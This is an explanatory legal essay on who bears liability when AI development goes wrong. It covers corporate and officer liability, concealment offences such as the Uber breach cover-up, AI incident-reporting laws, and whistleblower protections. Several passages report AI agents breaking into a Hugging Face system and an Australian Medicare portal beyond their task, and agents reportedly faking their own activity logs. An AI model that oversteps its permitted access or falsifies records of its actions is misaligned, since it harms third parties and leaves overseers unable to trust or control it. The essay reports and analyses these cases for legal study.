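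Shareholder lawsuits over failed oversight do not compensate the people who were hurt. Directors and officers owe the duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders, so a shareholder normally sues on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. In Boeing's case, the company received $237.5 million, while the families of the people who died in the crashes had to bring their own claims. Shareholders may also have profited from the cost-cutting that caused the harm.

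OpenAI and Anthropic use Delaware public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must also consider the people affected by the company's conduct. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty. If the model in the worked case disabled a hospital's network, the hospital would therefore have no claim under either rule.

### When the employer pays

The hospital's better option would be to sue the developer. Under the rule of *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The hospital would have to show that the engineer or another employee was at fault, but not that the company's leaders were.

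A company can also be guilty of a federal crime committed by an employee. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates its managers had paid to sugar shippers. The employee must generally have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company can be guilty even if it told the employee not to break the law.

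The rule makes the employer liable, not the employee's boss. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), a couple accused an estate agent of racial discrimination and also sued David Meyer, the president and sole owner of the agent's firm. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the firm could be liable for its agent's conduct, but that owning or running the firm did not automatically make Meyer liable. The rule means victims are paid by someone who can afford it, but shareholders bear the cost, and the people who made the decision may lose nothing.

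### The executive and the vice-president

The table assumes that starting a run without a required review is a crime and that the two criminal doctrines developed for other subjects apply to it. The developer is a Delaware company.

| Route | Executive | Vice-president |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a crime through others | Not guilty if she only wanted the schedule kept; probably guilty if she knew that the date ruled out a review and expected her staff to obey | Probably guilty, if they knew that the review was compulsory |
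| Command responsibility, using the civilian test | Guilty only if she knew that staff were skipping the review, or ignored information that clearly showed it, and failed to act | Guilty, though ordering the offence is already a more direct basis for blame |
| Responsible corporate officer | Probably guilty even if she knew nothing, unless she was powerless to prevent the run | Probably guilty, if they had authority over the run |
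| Duty of oversight | Liable to the company if she ignored warnings in bad faith | Liable to the company if they were an officer and knowingly caused it to break the law |

The vice-president would risk liability under all four, because they gave the instruction. Their best defence would be an honest belief that they had the authority to waive the review. That might defeat the claims that depend on wilfulness or bad faith, but it would not be a defence to an offence that requires only the power to prevent the violation.

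The executive's position depends much more on which doctrine applies. If she announced the schedule and asked nothing, the responsible corporate officer doctrine is probably the only one of the four under which she could be held liable. She could argue that the false project name hid the run from her. A court would then ask whether she could have prevented the deception, for example by requiring the reviewers' direct approval before the computers would start any large run. If such a check was practical and she never asked for one, the false name would not help her much. If she had introduced one and her staff had secretly disabled it, she could argue much more convincingly that she was powerless.

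## Concealment as a separate wrong

The false project name may help the executive, who can say that it hid the run from her. It makes things worse for the people who used it, because hiding the run or lying about it could be an offence even if no law required the safety review.

### Why hiding a lawful act can be a crime

In December 2001 the American businesswoman Martha Stewart sold her shares in a drug company a day before bad news about the company became public. Prosecutors never charged her with insider trading, but in 2004 a jury convicted her of conspiracy, obstruction and lying to investigators about the sale, and she spent five months in prison.

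One reason for punishing the lie separately is that investigators need true answers to find out whether anyone broke the law. If lying were an offence only when the underlying act was illegal, a guilty person would have little to lose by lying, since a successful lie would prevent anyone from proving the illegal act. Another is that even when dangerous conduct is lawful, officials and reviewers who know about it can act on it. In the worked case, the reviewers could have asked for repairs to the sandbox, and the regulator could have proposed a new rule.

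The main objection is that prosecutors who cannot prove a crime can create one by asking questions. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), investigators went to a union official's home and asked whether he had taken money from an employer. They already had records of the payments. He said no, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for that answer. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but worried that the law let prosecutors "manufacture crimes". Her worry is serious when agents surprise someone with a question whose answer they know, but it has much less force when a company has time to prepare an answer and the regulator has no other way to learn the truth.

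### From silence to obstruction

American law imposes no general duty to report other people's wrongdoing, so an engineer who learns that a colleague skipped the review and tells nobody may be acting badly but is usually not breaking the law. Silence becomes a legal wrong when a statute or contract requires someone to speak, and in AI law that duty normally falls on the company, not on its staff.

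A false statement can be an offence even if the speaker had no duty to say anything. The policy officer could have asked the regulator for more time, or declined to answer until a lawyer had looked at the question. A false record can mislead people for years after the person who made it has left. Obstruction means interfering with an official investigation or proceeding, which a person can do by lying, creating a false record or, sometimes, withholding information.

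Three federal statutes cover most of this:

- **False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001).** The defendant knowingly and wilfully makes a false statement, uses a document they know to be false, or conceals a fact by a trick or scheme. The subject must be within the federal government's jurisdiction. The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence an official decision, but it need not fool anyone. For concealment, courts generally require a legal duty to disclose the fact.
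- **False records (18 U.S.C. 1519).** The official text on GovInfo covers anyone who knowingly destroys, conceals or falsifies a record, or makes a false entry in one. The defendant must intend to impede or influence an investigation or another matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The investigation need not have started. The maximum sentence is 20 years, against five for most false statements.
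- **Misprision of felony (18 U.S.C. 4).** Someone has committed a federal felony, and the defendant knows it, does not report it, and takes an active step to conceal it. Knowing and staying silent is not enough.

A fourth statute, 18 U.S.C. 371, makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to defraud a federal agency "in any manner or for any purpose" if one of them acts on the plan (reproduced in Florida State University's *Environmental Crimes*). Courts have long read "defraud" to include obstructing an agency's work by deceit, so conspirators can be guilty even if what they hide is legal.

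### Joseph Sullivan and the Uber breach

Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating how a hacker had obtained data on tens of thousands of Uber drivers in 2014. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan gave FTC staff a presentation on the company's security, testified about its encryption, and supervised at least two of Uber's official statements.

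In late 2016 hackers broke in again in much the same way, this time taking records on about 57 million users and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. According to the Justice Department, Sullivan had testified about the same weakness ten days before. He told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out".

Sullivan and his staff paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewarded outside researchers for finding security flaws. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed non-disclosure agreements, which Sullivan had drafted with a lawyer on his team. The agreements described the hack as research and falsely stated that the hackers had not taken or stored any data. The hackers first signed under pseudonyms, then signed again with their real names after Uber identified them.

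Several people at Uber knew about the breach. Sullivan's team had helped track down the hackers, and Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed non-disclosure agreements. Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel, though he told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements assuring the FTC that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had exposed unencrypted data.

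Uber replaced Kalanick with Dara Khosrowshahi in 2017. Sullivan told the new chief executive about the hack, but left out how much Uber had paid the hackers and said they had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and drew up a new one with more reporting duties.

Prosecutors gave immunity to Craig Clark, an in-house lawyer who had worked for Sullivan, and he testified at the trial. They charged no other Uber executive, Fortune (2022) reported. On 5 October 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Sullivan of misprision and of obstructing the FTC's investigation. *Uber Data Breach Results in Corporate Cooperation and Executive Conviction*, a note by the law firm Sidley, says that he appears to be the first corporate executive prosecuted for his response to a crime by hackers.

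The government asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 Judge William Orrick gave Sullivan three years' probation, community service and a $50,000 fine, The Record reported. Orrick called the case unprecedented, noted that Sullivan had not stolen any money, and wondered why prosecutors had not charged Kalanick (Atkins, *Ex-Uber Exec Gets Probation For Obstructing 2016 Hack*, 2023). Sullivan told the court that he "should have fought for transparency" (Axios, *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach*, 2023).

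The appeals court upheld both convictions in March 2025 and amended its opinion that November. Sullivan made three main arguments:

1. The trial judge should have told the jury to look for a link, or "nexus", between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The court replied that the ordinary elements of the offence already imply one. The jury had to find that an investigation was pending, that he knew of it, and that he intentionally and corruptly tried to obstruct it.
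2. He personally had no duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The court did not decide whether that mattered, because Uber admitted that it had such a duty. Any jury that found he had withheld information to influence the investigation must also have found that he caused Uber to break its duty.
3. There was no felony to conceal, because the agreements had authorised the hack afterwards. The court held that permission to enter a computer counts only if the person has it at the time. Otherwise, it warned, hackers could steal data and demand retroactive permission as part of the ransom.

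A manager cannot use later paperwork to turn a completed crime into research, although a company may be able to give late approval to work that missed a review. The court also noted that the agreements left out the downloaded data. Sullivan would have had no reason to misdescribe the hack if he had believed that the agreements made it lawful.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, as its *Order List* (2026) records.

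### When the boss already knows

Sullivan also argued that he could not have caused Uber to withhold information about the breach, because he had told its chief executive, Kalanick. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in a footnote, saying it had no legal support and did not cover everything he had allegedly hidden. Telling Kalanick did not inform the FTC, which was entitled to the information. A superior who knowingly allows a concealment may also be guilty, but this does not clear the subordinate.

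Dozens of security chiefs argued after the verdict that Kalanick and Clark had made Sullivan a scapegoat, The Record reported. Orrick's question about Kalanick was fair, but what Sullivan told Kalanick about the "contract" does not establish that Kalanick knew what Uber was telling the FTC, and Kalanick did not testify at the trial. If he did know, that would be a reason to prosecute him too, but it would hardly excuse Sullivan, who had testified to the FTC himself and approved the later statements.

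Clark's immunity should not reassure junior staff either. Prosecutors grant immunity when they need a witness against someone they consider more important, and an employee cannot know in advance whether they will be offered it. An employee who has told a superior about a problem should therefore ask whether the company has informed the people entitled to know, particularly if the employee is helping to prepare what the company sends to those people.

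### What AI developers must report

Sullivan's case depended on a duty that Uber admitted. AI developers now have reporting duties in California and the European Union, and will have them in New York from 1 January 2027.

| Law | What to report | To whom | How fast | False statements covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the company's framework |
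| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | False statements by large developers, for which the attorney general can sue |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request from the Commission |

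The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, requires a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. The EU's AI Act regulates models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear how far these duties apply to a model that has never been released.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. Little of this reaches the public. The Office of Emergency Services reports to the legislature and the governor, but the Act (text on Counsel Stack) requires it to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

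None of these laws would have required the developer in the worked case to report the skipped review as an incident at the time, because skipping a review is a breach of procedure and the duty to report begins only when something goes wrong with a model.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Even a serious failure may fall outside these duties. In July 2026, five days after Hugging Face disclosed a breach, OpenAI voluntarily announced that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test. Lawyers doubted at the time that any state law would have required the announcement.

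California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, and has three parts:

- **The model used deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents might have done this by cheating on the test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have simply tried everything that could solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had hidden their actions.
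- **It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.** OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in a closed environment, and had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. This part is therefore arguably met.
- **The deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** The Act sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena considered this part the hardest to satisfy, because the attack did limited damage and was a long way from a disaster on that scale.

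KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says more firmly that the Act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems closer to the Act's wording, which excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* repeats Politico's report that the attack did not trigger the law.

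Later evidence strengthens the case that the incident was reportable, although the doubt about catastrophic risk remains. Mission Local reports that the research group METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception than stealing an answer does.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether it must report it, although reports are meant to prompt such investigations. As a result, a company that investigates less carefully may find less to report. They also point out that even a compulsory report need contain little more than a date and a short summary. They would make developers report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is harmed. Fortune (2026) reported that, about a month after the attack, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen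 SB 53.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was slower to disclose another incident. In June 2026, one of its internal agents broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent read non-public statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

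Australia's government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the incident on 23 November. From these, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* put together a timeline, in Australian time:

- **19 June:** The agent entered the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs.
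- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed the security flaw and took the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learned of the breach.

OpenAI therefore told Australia about the breach 29 days after its security team recorded it, about two weeks later than SB 53 would have allowed for a reportable incident. The timeline's entry for August mentions only the security team, so it doesn't show when the company's executives found out. The Australian government caused some of the later delay. Its officials also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without their consent, but they were briefing their minister at the time, so they were not hiding the breach from the person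 who oversaw them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) confirms that OpenAI learned of the access in August. Kwon said the company delayed telling those affected because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He accepted that it should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

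ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and that his government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. The published timeline does not show that anyone at OpenAI delayed on purpose. Kwon described a slow investigation, which is very different from Sullivan's drafting a false agreement and approving misleading statements. The delay still left a government website exposed for four weeks after OpenAI knew about the hole. Australia is considering a compulsory reporting scheme, which OpenAI says it would welcome. If the scheme set a fixed deadline, a late report would break the rule whatever the company's motives.

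### The false name and the false answer

The engineer's false entry was meant to mislead the company's own reviewers. That alone would not violate section 1519, which requires intent to affect a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. If the manager had said that the false name would keep the run out of a federal inspector's search, and the engineer had entered it for that reason, section 1519 could apply even if no inspection had begun. In the classified variant, the false name could also mislead the agency paying for the run, which makes a federal charge more likely.

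If no federal agency is involved, the false name may be only a breach of company rules, though the engineer could still lose their job for it. The moral difference is small, because the reviewers were the people best placed to prevent an accident. Showing that the vice-president knew about the name would not help the engineer, just as Kalanick's knowledge of the agreements did not help Sullivan.

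The policy officer's liability depends on which regulator asked and what the officer believed. An officer who knowingly gave a federal regulator a false answer about the review would probably violate section 1001, since whether a review took place could easily influence what the regulator did next. If the regulator was already investigating the company, the lie could also be obstruction. Section 1001 does not normally cover a lie to a Californian regulator, but if the review was part of the company's published framework, the answer would be a false statement about compliance with that framework, for which SB 53 makes the developer liable.

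Suppose instead that the officer believed the manager, and the engineer later reveals that there was no review. The officer ought to correct the answer. But if the officer says nothing and the regulator never asks again, a prosecutor would have to find a legal duty to correct it, and that duty may belong only to the company. If the officer repeats the answer in the next letter, that is a new statement, which the officer now knows is false.

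Other employees can also become liable at this stage. If the officer lied to a federal regulator, that lie is itself a felony. A colleague who learns of the lie and keeps quiet is not guilty of misprision, but one who backdates a review to match the letter could be guilty of both misprision and falsifying a record.

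## Refusing an order and reporting it

The engineer in the worked case could have refused to enter the false name, and could have told the reviewers about the run. The engineer might have lost their job for doing either, and a person with a lot to lose seems less to blame for going along. How harshly we should judge people who do neither therefore depends partly on how well the law protects those who refuse or report.

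### The fairness argument

An argument in the engineer's defence has three premises:

1. It is fair to blame someone for obeying only if they had a real alternative.
2. Refusing is a real alternative only if the person can bear the cost.
3. The cost depends largely on legal protection, because a company that may lawfully dismiss people for refusing can make refusal very expensive.

If all three premises are true, we can blame people less for obeying when the protection for refusing is weaker. The first premise resembles the Nuremberg condition that a "moral choice" was possible.

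The usual reply is that an employee, unlike a soldier, can nearly always resign. This is true of most AI staff, but some would pay much more than others:

- **Unvested equity.** These are shares that employees receive only if they stay long enough. Someone who resigns gives up a future gain, perhaps millions of dollars, but usually keeps their savings and can find other well-paid work. Losing the chance to become rich is a weak excuse for endangering hospital patients.
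- **A visa.** Engineers on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, normally have up to 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. For a family with children at school, that is a much heavier loss than shares.
- **A security clearance.** An engineer in classified work may need a clearance for any similar job. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny one. An engineer whose manager questions their reliability after a quarrel could lose a career with little chance to contest it.

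Engineers who could have resigned therefore cannot claim that they had no alternative, but they are not all equally to blame. How much hardship we can expect someone to accept also depends on the danger. An engineer who expects the model to disable a hospital's network should probably refuse even if it means having to leave the country, but nobody should have to do that over a form that is a week late. If a company makes refusal ruinous, it takes on the blame that its employees lose. Otherwise it could reduce the total blame for a wrong by threatening its staff.

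The engineer also had less drastic options than resigning, such as asking the manager to put the instruction in writing or starting the run under its true name. Resigning would not necessarily help anyone. An engineer who quietly leaves a covert programme takes no further part in it, but the reviewers still know nothing about the run. The researcher Jacob Coxon, by contrast, spoke publicly when he left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that alarm grew as a result.

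### Rights and duties

An employee has a right to refuse a task if the employer may not punish them for declining it, and a duty to refuse if carrying it out would be wrong. Rights and duties to report work the same way. AI staff have some of these rights, but few legal duties to refuse or report beyond those that everyone has.

California protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation. But in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), an appeals court held that an employee who refuses must show that the activity would have been illegal, whereas one who reports it needs only reasonable cause to believe it was. The law would probably protect the engineer for refusing to start the run if the missing review was part of the company's framework under SB 53. But the company could probably dismiss the engineer for refusing if the review was only a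 voluntary promise.

New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It protects people who refuse to take part in an activity, even a legal one, that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Federal law gives lorry drivers a similar right to refuse to drive a vehicle that they reasonably fear could seriously injure them or the public. Some workers can therefore already refuse dangerous but lawful work, but Congress has not created such a right for AI staff.

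An engineer has a legal duty to refuse a task when carrying it out would be a crime. Otherwise, the duty to refuse is moral. The duty to report is usually moral too, because SB 53 requires the developer, not its staff, to report incidents. The duty to report is stronger when the danger is serious and a report is likely to reduce it. It is also stronger for members of the safety team, because colleagues rely on them to speak up.

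Licensed engineers have more explicit duties. The ethics code of America's National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to hold public safety "paramount". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Many state licensing boards have similar rules and can revoke the licence of an engineer who breaks them.

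A licence also makes refusal more effective. If a bridge design needs a licensed engineer's seal, a manager whose engineer refuses must find another licensed engineer, who has the same duty. An engineer needs no licence to train an AI model, so the manager in the worked case could turn to any capable colleague. However, many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so licences are far from universal even in older industries. A licensing board for AI would also need standards for a safe training run, about which competent researchers still disagree.

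### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

In 2024 OpenAI asked the departing researcher Daniel Kokotajlo to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by declining. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo had already earned this equity, so the threat was worse than losing future shares, and resigning did not free him from it.

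OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that company documents bearing his signature gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' equity. He may not have read every clause, but he was responsible for what he signed.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Among other things, they asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticising their safety practices, and to let staff raise concerns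 anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

A company can still discourage criticism by dismissing critics, or by making staff think it would. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said its decision had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. The timing fits either account, since an employer may discover real misconduct by someone who has recently complained. Colleagues who cannot tell which account is true may keep quiet in either case.

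### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added protections for AI staff to California's existing whistleblower law. The table compares these with the other main laws and with a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom, outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | A suspected breach of any law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency |
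| SB 53's additional protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general or a federal authority |
| New York's general law | Employees and individual contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A public body |
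| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Employees and contractors | A suspected breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others who work with the company | A suspected breach of EU law in the areas the directive covers, including the AI Act | National authorities or EU bodies; sometimes the public |

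SB 53 also protects people who report to a manager or to a colleague with the power to investigate, but it does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. According to the text on Counsel Stack, large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done about the report. Officers and directors must see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them. In the worked case, the board could learn of the missing review this way without the vice-president being able to stop it.

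An employee who sues must show that their report contributed to the company's action against them. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This would make a dispute over a dismissal like the one at OpenAI easier for the employee to win, but only if the report qualified for protection. A concern about children using a product is probably not a catastrophic risk under the Act, so an employee who reported one would need reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law.

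Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

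Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this threshold because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of risk so precisely. Read literally, the definition would not let an employee report a risk of 49 deaths that broke no law. It also excludes cyberattacks of any size that a person directs the model to carry out. Employees responsible for managing these risks may use the internal channel if they report in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. An employee who reports an honest but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim if the company identifies them and retaliates.

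The institute explains that any employee may report a breach of the Act itself, however small the danger. The engineer would therefore not need to estimate how many people the model might kill before reporting that the company had skipped a review required by its published framework. The critics sometimes make the Act sound narrower, as when Sayidali and colleagues write that it protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

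The threshold matters when nobody has broken the law. Suppose the company's framework did not require a review for this run, but the engineer knew the sandbox had security flaws. The engineer would have to belong to the protected group, and it is unclear whether someone who mainly runs training jobs does. The engineer would also need reasonable cause to believe that an escape could cause harm on the scale the Act requires, and disabling one hospital's network might not be enough.

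Contractors have even less protection. Developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour, so they may be the first to find a problem, but neither SB 53 nor California's general law covers them. Amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower provisions, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A contractor who has worked full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that they are an employee. Other contractors depend on the company's goodwill or another state's law.

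Even a protected report may achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that doesn't break any law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the prospect of a lawsuit by the employee probably deters retaliation more.

### The federal bill

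Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would close much of the gap in protection for people who report lawful dangers, because it would treat a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger as an "AI violation" even if no other law forbade it. A contractor who found holes in a sandbox, and saw the company start the run anyway, could report this to a regulator or a member of Congress. A company that punished the contractor might have to take them back and pay double their lost wages, and it could not use a contract to force the dispute into private arbitration.

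The bill includes no right to refuse. The company could not dismiss the engineer for reporting the run, but might still dismiss them for declining to start it. Protecting reports but not refusals is easy to defend in ordinary workplaces, where a report leaves the decision to someone else while a refusal can stop the work. It is harder to defend when starting the run is itself dangerous, because a regulator may not read the report until the run is over.

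Developers can reasonably worry that employees will reveal trade secrets merely because they disagree about risk. The bill limits this danger by protecting only reports made to officials or to responsible people inside the company. In *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During a Starting Point Interview*, published by his office, Senator Chuck Grassley says he does not mean to abolish non-disclosure agreements or companies' right to confidentiality.

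In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating that bill in early December. If neither bill passes with these protections before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

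### Cover in the European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants, as well as relatives who could suffer at work because of a report. Whoever makes the report must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They may go to the authorities without telling the company first, and the European Commission's AI Office has its own channel for such reports. They may also go public if the authorities do not act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

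The directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law, though these include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically breaking them. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a dangerous training run might not count as a breach. It also excludes AI used only for military or national security purposes. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco could not count on it for protection from an American employer.

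### Reporting a classified programme

In the classified variant, SB 53 is less useful because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. But an engineer at a defence contractor is also protected by 10 U.S.C. 4701, which is stronger in one respect. The contractor may not punish an employee for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct causing it is lawful. The employee can report to the company's responsible managers, the Defense Department's inspector general, an official who oversees the contract, or a member of Congress.

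Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies have separate rules. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Urgent concerns include serious abuses and breaches of law, but not differences of opinion about public policy. An agency could therefore dismiss a warning about a badly tested model as a technical or policy dispute, especially if no rule required the test.

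These channels depend on officials passing complaints on. In August 2019 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". The congressional intelligence committees received it about six weeks after the employee filed it, and an AI training run could easily finish in that time.

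Secrecy also limits whom an engineer can consult. The engineer cannot show classified documents to a newspaper or an ordinary lawyer, and even an official with a clearance may lack access to a special programme. Federal law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance as punishment for a lawful report, but the engineer would normally have to complain within the government, because courts rarely review such decisions. According to a Senate press release on Capitol Releases, government employees who report problems as part of their ordinary job have to meet a more difficult standard to prove retaliation than other whistleblowers do. That is a poor rule for the agency's safety reviewers, whose job is largely to report problems.

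### When the person reporting took part

An engineer who has already entered the false name may hesitate to report it, because the report would also be a confession. Whistleblower laws limit what an employer can do to the engineer, but they do not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The federal bill would protect only a "lawful act" of reporting, so it would not cover the false entry. Another federal statute gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law, but that immunity also covers only the disclosure.

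Bradley Birkenfeld's case shows that the law can punish someone for taking part in wrongdoing and separately reward them for reporting it. Birkenfeld was a banker at UBS who helped rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities. In 2007 he told the US government how the bank did it, and his information helped expose thousands of accounts. But prosecutors said he had concealed his dealings with his own largest client. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in 2009 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. In 2012, soon after his release, the tax authorities paid him a reward of $104 million.

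Participants who want to avoid prosecution need a promise from the prosecutor, preferably before they confess. Some receive immunity, as Craig Clark did in the Uber case. Others plead guilty and hope for cooperation credit, a lighter sentence in return for helping to convict somebody else. Cooperation credit is much less certain than immunity because the judge still decides the sentence. James Liang cooperated in the Volkswagen case and received a longer sentence than prosecutors had requested.

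A published leniency policy is more predictable. The Justice Department's antitrust division promises not to prosecute an individual who reports a price-fixing cartel before the division has heard of it, if the person confesses fully, did not coerce others and was not the leader or originator. In 2024 the department's criminal division began a similar pilot programme for certain other corporate crimes, including fraud in federal contracts, but it excludes chief executives and the organisers of the scheme. The programme might help the engineer in the classified variant if the company had defrauded the agency. No comparable policy covers unsafe AI development in general.

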